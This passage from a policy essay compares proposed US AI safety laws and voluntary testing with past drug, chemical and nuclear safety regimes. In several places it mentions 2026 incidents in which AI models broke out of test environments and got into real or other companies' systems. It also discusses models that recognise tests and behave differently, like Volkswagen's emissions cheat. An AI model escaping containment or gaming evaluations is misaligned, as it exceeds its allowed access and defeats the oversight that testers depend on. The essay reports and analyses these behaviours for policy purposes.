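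The 2026 incidents may be the first test of these powers. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. The investigations are still only planned. In October, The Next Web had reported that the Commission was asking both companies how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers thought an exemption for research put such testing outside the Act.

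If those lawyers are right, the Act has the same gap as most product safety law, which does not apply until a company puts a product on the market. Unlike a medicine stored in a laboratory, an AI model can do damage outside the company developing it before the company has decided whether to release it.

### Congress from July to September

As in 1937, bills were pending before the incidents became public. Senator Josh Hawley had introduced one in September 2025. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* explains that it would make the Energy Department test advanced systems and fine developers at least $1 million a day for not complying. The bill remains in committee. A year after Hawley introduced it, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that he and Senator Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote.

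The FRONTIER Act also grew out of an earlier draft, of nearly 300 pages. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, days after the OpenAI incident became known. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes Representative Erin Houchin calling that week's escape exactly the kind of event that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". On the same day, two other members introduced a bill that would require developers to be able to slow or shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

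In July, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill that would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) their models at least 21 days before release or pay at least $100,000 a day (PolicyRisk, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*). The law firm King & Spalding pointed out that the NSA could only offer guidance on what it found, so the bill would require a government check before release but not a licence. In September, Warner tried to pass a bill giving the government 45 days of access before release, but a Republican objection blocked it. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Warner would keep trying.

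Senators from both parties were meanwhile negotiating a broader law. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The negotiators also wanted federal power to block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Six companies signed the voluntary White House accord that day, but the timing does not show that the accord stalled the talks.

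### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI

By early December, three more ambitious proposals were under consideration. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them for Transformer, an AI policy newsletter that favours strong rules. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place.

| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
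| Status on 5 December | Revised by Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, on 3 December | Discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Who can stop a release | The government, if a model is dangerous | The government, by refusing approval | The commerce secretary |

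MONITOR is closest to the 1962 drug law because a developer would need approval before every release of an advanced model. SAFE AI would require models to meet government standards, let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve, and hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others. FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standards.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have the Commerce Department license private outside organisations to assess developers that had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. An assessor could lose its licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give assessors a reason to be strict that auditors hired by companies under the White House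 accord may lack.

The same text defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Elixir Sulfanilamide would have met that threshold, but the 13 deaths in St. Louis that helped bring about the 1902 vaccine law would not, nor would the known harm from any AI incident of 2026. A developer would also have to report a "loss of control", however little harm it caused, but the bill's definitions do not explain the term.

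Supporters of mandatory testing disagree about who should do it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, says that because there are only about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private industry, though its strength would be limited by CAISI's staff and tools. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, would use both government and outside testers. An aide said in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) that national security experts might be needed to test for weapons risks, while outside groups could test whether models deceive their operators.

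Approval at release would come too late to prevent incidents like those of 2026, whoever does the testing. SAFE AI would partly fix this by requiring tests before a company uses a model internally. But tests can also go wrong, as they did at UK AISI, so the testers need rules too.

None of these duties would start soon. The July version of FRONTIER gave officials 180 days to write the main rules, and large developers a year to publish safety frameworks and arrange a first audit. SAFE AI would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call that delay the bill's biggest problem, and they give no starting date for MONITOR. OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5 eighteen months ago. Official deadlines also slip, as the CPSC's did for its toy-testing rule.

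Neither chamber has passed any of the three bills, and any that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control Congress, which may help, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

The incidents seem to have strengthened the proposals more than they started the debate, much as the 1937 deaths did with the drug law. The original FRONTIER Act would have overridden some state laws, and the revised one would not. Jacobs justified SAFE AI by pointing to models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The midterm elections and warnings from AI researchers also changed the politics that autumn, so the incidents were not the only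 cause of the stronger proposals.

### Developers' requests and the replies

Several developers say they want binding rules. OpenAI published its proposal in June, and in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, backed Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, was pleased that the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation", but wanted a law that covered every company, including those that had not volunteered.

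In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments and outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called this plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). His suspicion is reasonable, since large vaccine producers welcomed strict licensing in 1902 partly because it hurt small competitors. But the current bills are poorly suited to shutting out small competitors. Even the lower tier of the July FRONTIER Act covered only developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, which would exempt nearly every start-up.

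Companies can also capture a law by weakening it, and critics accused Anthropic of this in October over a draft bill it circulated in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above FRONTIER's thresholds, and developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than FRONTIER and might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company called its proposals sensible but said it would revise the draft.

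The White House and some Republicans in Congress still prefer voluntary standards. A good argument for these standards is that they can take effect sooner. The companies that signed the accord have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Even if Congress passed SAFE AI next month, its main duties could not begin before the middle of 2028. NHTSA made a similar argument when it chose the carmakers' braking promise over a regulation. Some Republicans who accept a federal law want it to replace state rules. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, favours "independent judges" of AI safety but also wants to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws".

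Campaigners reject both self-regulation and a weak federal law that overrides the states. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, published by ARI (2026), 20 organisations asked for government safety standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The signatories included Consumer Reports, which had exposed the deaths in Fisher-Price's sleepers, and Public Citizen, which had petitioned for a braking rule in 2016. They called the companies' voluntary commitments a step forward but said these would "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

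## Why voluntary programmes hold or fail, and how far this applies to AI

Researchers have tested whether voluntary commitments work in older industries by comparing companies that joined a programme with similar companies that did not. Much of this research concerns Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's safety and environmental code.

### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish between companies. In October 1989 the industry's trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

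The codes listed over 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions. A company could meet the pollution code's requirement for continuing reductions by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress. The association, whose approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had not expelled anyone for falling short.

In 2000, King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether a programme like this could work without penalties. They used government records of toxic releases from 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996, and measured performance in three steps:

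1. They added up each plant's releases of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
2. They estimated what a plant of that size and type would normally release, and compared this with what it did release.
3. They averaged the results for each company and tracked them from year to year.

In 1990 the members tended to be larger and better known than non-members, and to pollute more for their type of business. They also improved more slowly over the following years. When King and Lenox compared each company only with its own record, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but few companies joined or left during the period, so this comparison rested on little data. The evidence that the programme failed to speed up improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence that it slowed improvement down.

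The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly 50% over the decade. Reductions sped up after 1990, but only among companies outside Responsible Care. Anyone who looked only at members would have seen falling emissions and might have credited the programme.

### Joining for cover and sharing a reputation

Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, names three problems that can undermine voluntary programmes. Weak performers may join to hide among better companies (adverse selection). Members may sign the code but do little to follow it (moral hazard). Companies may benefit from a good reputation that others have worked to protect (free riding).

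The slower improvement of members fits the second problem. The evidence that poor performers joined to hide their records is weaker than it looks, because many of the 1990 members had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed and became participants by not resigning. King and Lenox also found no sign that dirtier companies rushed to join later.

A shared reputation gives companies a reason both to cooperate and to free-ride. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, by Barnett and King, cites a 1985 study co-written by Sam Peltzman in which a drug recall by one company reduced the value of 50 rivals' shares by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, GM lost more than the company that issued the recall. In the chemical industry, Barnett and King found that an accident at one company did more harm to the others after a major crisis, and less harm once Responsible Care existed.

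So the programme appears to have protected the industry's reputation without getting its members to cut toxic emissions faster. This is worrying because a bad reputation was the main pressure on companies to improve. However, *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* used ten years of data on chemical companies and found evidence that they took part to sustain a generally useful institution, rather than for benefits reserved for members.

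### Fewer accidents but no less pollution

A later study, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, reached a more favourable result on a different measure, accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. It covered 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. Members had more of these accidents, 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12 for other companies, but they might have run more dangerous plants to begin with.

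To allow for this, the researchers looked at how much of each company's toxic releases consisted of air pollutants it already had to control by law. A company with a high share gave up little by pledging to reduce pollution, so it was more likely to join. The researchers assumed that the share did not affect accidents directly. They estimated that members would have had 4.31 accidents a year per 100 plants without Responsible Care and had 1.32 with it, a 69% reduction. The result depends heavily on the assumption about the share and is significant only at the 10% level, which is weak by the usual standards.

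Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also report that members did not reduce their toxic pollution, and they have a plausible explanation for the contrast. Accidents expose a company to lawsuits and higher insurance costs, and managers can prevent many of them cheaply by watching more closely. Reducing pollution often requires new equipment and may save the company nothing. Before free repairs became compulsory, GM followed the same pattern, paying for a $2 splash plate but not for a heater repair costing at least $150.

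If this explanation is right, a voluntary regime should work best on faults that are cheap to fix and would otherwise hurt the maker. AI developers' behaviour so far largely fits this pattern. OpenAI fixed two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day after CAISI reported them. Holding back a finished model costs a developer far more, and no outside tester is known to have caused a developer to do so.

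### Legal pressure and outside audits

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to policing themselves. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if the plants had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor records followed through less often, which suggests self-policing is least reliable at the plants where the public most needs it.

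These results cast some doubt on the idea that a regulatory threat makes promises credible. Regular inspection seems to help, but companies told to sign or face sanctions may sign without making much effort to comply. On this evidence, the White House's warnings are less likely to change AI developers' behaviour than frequent checks by people who understand the models, although AI companies may respond differently from factories.

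Outside audits have had disappointing results in the chemical industry. In 2002, an industry representative responded to a Fuqua study of pollution by saying that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary programme, then made third-party certification compulsory for members from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with other companies at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents.

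These studies cannot rule out a small benefit, but they are a warning for the White House accord, which also relies on outside auditors. King notes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that the more successful programmes often use third-party checks, but also that effective ones face pressure from campaigners or a possible law.

The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo third-party audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. It doesn't compare members with non-members, so its figures don't show whether the programme made a difference. Such comparisons can change the conclusion. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions* (Innes and Sam, 2008) describes a dispute over 33/50, a government programme that asked companies to reduce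 toxic releases. One study credited the programme with significant reductions, while another argued that the effect disappeared after allowing for changes over time.

King and Lenox could compare companies' pollution only because American law made factories publish their toxic releases, and they wrote that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. Such a study would be very hard in AI today, because few test results are public.

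### The case for drug-style approval

If voluntary programmes tend to fail without strong outside checks, one answer is to require approval before sale. *Safe before sale* (2023), by the British research body the Ada Lovelace Institute, considers how the FDA's methods could apply to foundation models, AI models that people can use for many tasks. It draws on a literature review and interviews with 20 experts, and mainly compares foundation models with Class III medical devices, the FDA's highest-risk category. The institute judged that the models were at least as complex as these devices and potentially just as dangerous.

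The institute attributed the FDA's success in reducing risk partly to companies bearing the burden of proof and partly to the agency's legal right to see their data. The FDA also agrees the test protocol with the company in advance. The institute recommended mandatory approval before release, compulsory notice of large training runs, and powers to restrict or retire harmful models. It wanted the regulator to be funded on a similar scale to those in other safety-critical fields, and pointed out that Britain's aviation regulator had a revenue of £140 million and over 1,000 staff.

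The institute also listed drawbacks: compliance costs could favour large companies, the FDA mostly tests products for narrow uses, and a new regulator might depend too much on the industry for expertise. But Andrew Strait, one of the institute's associate directors, said in Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* that "we cannot rely on the goodwill of AI companies".

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, who co-wrote the 2007 study of the 1938 drug law, argued that a simple copy of drug approval would suit frontier models badly because the product is hard to define, nobody can reliably estimate the odds of the possible harms, and several companies may share responsibility for one system. They thought better tests and experience with other rules could overcome some of these difficulties. *Certified Safe* (2024) favours seriously considering approval,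 but makes seven recommendations for governments to pursue before applying it to frontier models.

The AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation* argues that approval suits particular applications better than the underlying models. A regulator can check whether an AI system reads X-rays accurately, but it may never be able to list everything that could go wrong with a general-purpose model. That is a good reason to test medical uses separately, but approving applications doesn't address a model that helps someone attack a computer network, because the attacker will not submit that use for approval.

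Opponents worry most about delay. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the Trump administration was considering releasing advanced models only after they had been "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, played this down. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* responds with the case of propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. The FDA did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The post argues that officials are blamed for a dangerous drug but rarely for deaths among patients still waiting for a good one.

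That is a good argument, and it applies to any model that would help doctors or network defenders. But the post also contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months that many AI models last. The drug figure covers everything from discovery to registration, including years of laboratory work and trials as well as the FDA's review. We can infer little from it about how long a review of a finished AI model would take.

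The post accepts voluntary testing, so the practical question is how well it can work for AI. Several features of AI make voluntary tests harder to run or less useful than tests of older products, while others help.

### The lack of a clear pass mark

Simple animal experiments in 1937 would have shown that Massengill's solvent was poisonous, and the animals' deaths would have been hard to dispute as evidence. AI tests rarely produce such a clear result. Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company's network in three out of ten attempts, but there was no agreed limit for judging whether that was too many.

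Voluntary testing is less likely to work if nobody has defined a failure, because a developer can accept every finding and still release the model, or decide after seeing a bad score that the test was flawed. Developers and government testers could reduce this problem without a law by agreeing on the test and the pass mark beforehand, as device makers do with the FDA. None of the published agreements provides for this.

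### Rare failures and models that recognise tests

A tester can also miss a danger because it is rare. In Anthropic's first three incidents of 2026, models got into real systems in about one test run in 23,500. The table gives the chance that a tester would see no failures, assuming every run has the same, independent risk of failure.

| How often the model fails | 100 test runs | 1,000 test runs | 10,000 test runs |
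|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 100 | 37% | Under 0.01% | Almost zero |
| 1 run in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| 1 run in 23,500 | 99.6% | 96% | 65% |

Even 10,000 clean runs would therefore be weak evidence against a failure as rare as Anthropic's. Millions of people may use a popular model every day, so a fault that testers would probably never see could still occur often in ordinary use. Developers can run many tests cheaply, which helps only if the tests resemble real conditions.

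A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, whereas a medicine has the same chemistry in a trial as in a patient's home. The closest product precedent is Volkswagen's diesel cars, which the company programmed to reduce emissions during official tests. An AI model may learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it. This makes UK AISI's better results for newer Claude models uncertain.

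A model's ability to recognise a test would weaken compulsory testing too, but it probably does more damage to voluntary testing. To find out whether a model recognised a test, testers need its internal workings and training records as well as its answers. When testing is voluntary, a company can offer remote access to the model and refuse the rest.

### Models that stay inside the company

Product safety testing usually happens before a sale. A developer can use a model for its own research or programming without selling it, and CAISI's 2024 agreements described access in relation to a public release. A model used only internally may therefore never reach the point where its developer has agreed to involve the government.

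The usual pressures to test are weaker too. Customers cannot demand tests of a model they do not know about, and a hidden model does not affect the developer's reputation until something goes wrong. The developer still has its own reasons to prevent damage to its computers and theft of its files. By the reasoning of the chemical accident study, it is likely to handle those dangers fairly well but take less care to prevent harm to outsiders.

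Internal use makes voluntary testing less likely to work. The White House accord partly addresses this by covering controls during training as well as use. The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal to require notice of large training runs would go further, because officials would know a model was coming before the company decided what to do with it.

### Released weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them. Inspectors could trace Elixir Sulfanilamide through shipping records and sales slips, but nobody keeps equivalent records of private copies of a model. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that hosting platforms remove harmful models, which would prevent some new downloads but leave existing copies in use.

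Voluntary testing of open models is therefore less likely to prevent harm, since a company that skips a test cannot recall the model later. However, outsiders can examine a published model without the developer's permission, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's, and publish a poor result. This gives careless developers some reason to worry about their reputations, but the result comes after release.

### Models that change within months

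Voluntary arrangements can adapt faster than laws. A developer and a testing institute can add a new cyberattack exercise within weeks, whereas the CPSC took 38 months to approve its toy-testing rule. Frontier AI changes so quickly that a detailed legal standard may be out of date before it takes effect.

Rapid model turnover also makes each test a greater burden on the developer. If a model lasts 10 to 15 months, a 30-day review takes up roughly 7% to 10% of that time, and a competitor may release something better in the meantime. Test results also go out of date. The AMA's Council usually accepted a medicine for three years, which would cover several generations of AI models.

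On balance, rapid change makes companies less likely to keep up a demanding voluntary programme, but it also strengthens the case for letting experts revise the tests without new legislation. Congress could make testing mandatory for developers and let a technical body decide the content of the tests, much as it did for toys.

### A small number of developers

The difference that most favours voluntary testing in AI is that only a few companies build frontier models. In a large industry, each company can leave the work to others and hope that nobody notices. In a small group, one large company may value the shared reputation enough to do more than its share, and everyone can see who has stayed out. All twenty carmakers that made the braking promise eventually kept it.

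American nuclear power is an even closer precedent. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another. Its founding chairman explained that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. They suggest that it did better than Responsible Care because it had fewer members, government regulation limited competition between them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could punish a company that ignored its peers. The institute twice passed its assessment of a member to the Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

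AI has few companies, as nuclear power does, but unlike nuclear operators they compete, racing to release better models. Developers in China and France also have little reason to worry about the reputation of American companies. Having few developers makes cooperation more likely, but they could agree to do less, as the carmakers appear to have done over smog controls.

The Commission's power to close a plant also has no settled equivalent in American AI testing. CAISI can tell a developer that its model is dangerous, but it cannot pass the finding to a regulator with clear authority to stop a release. The government did force Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, but it used export controls, and no rule specifies which test result would lead to such an order.
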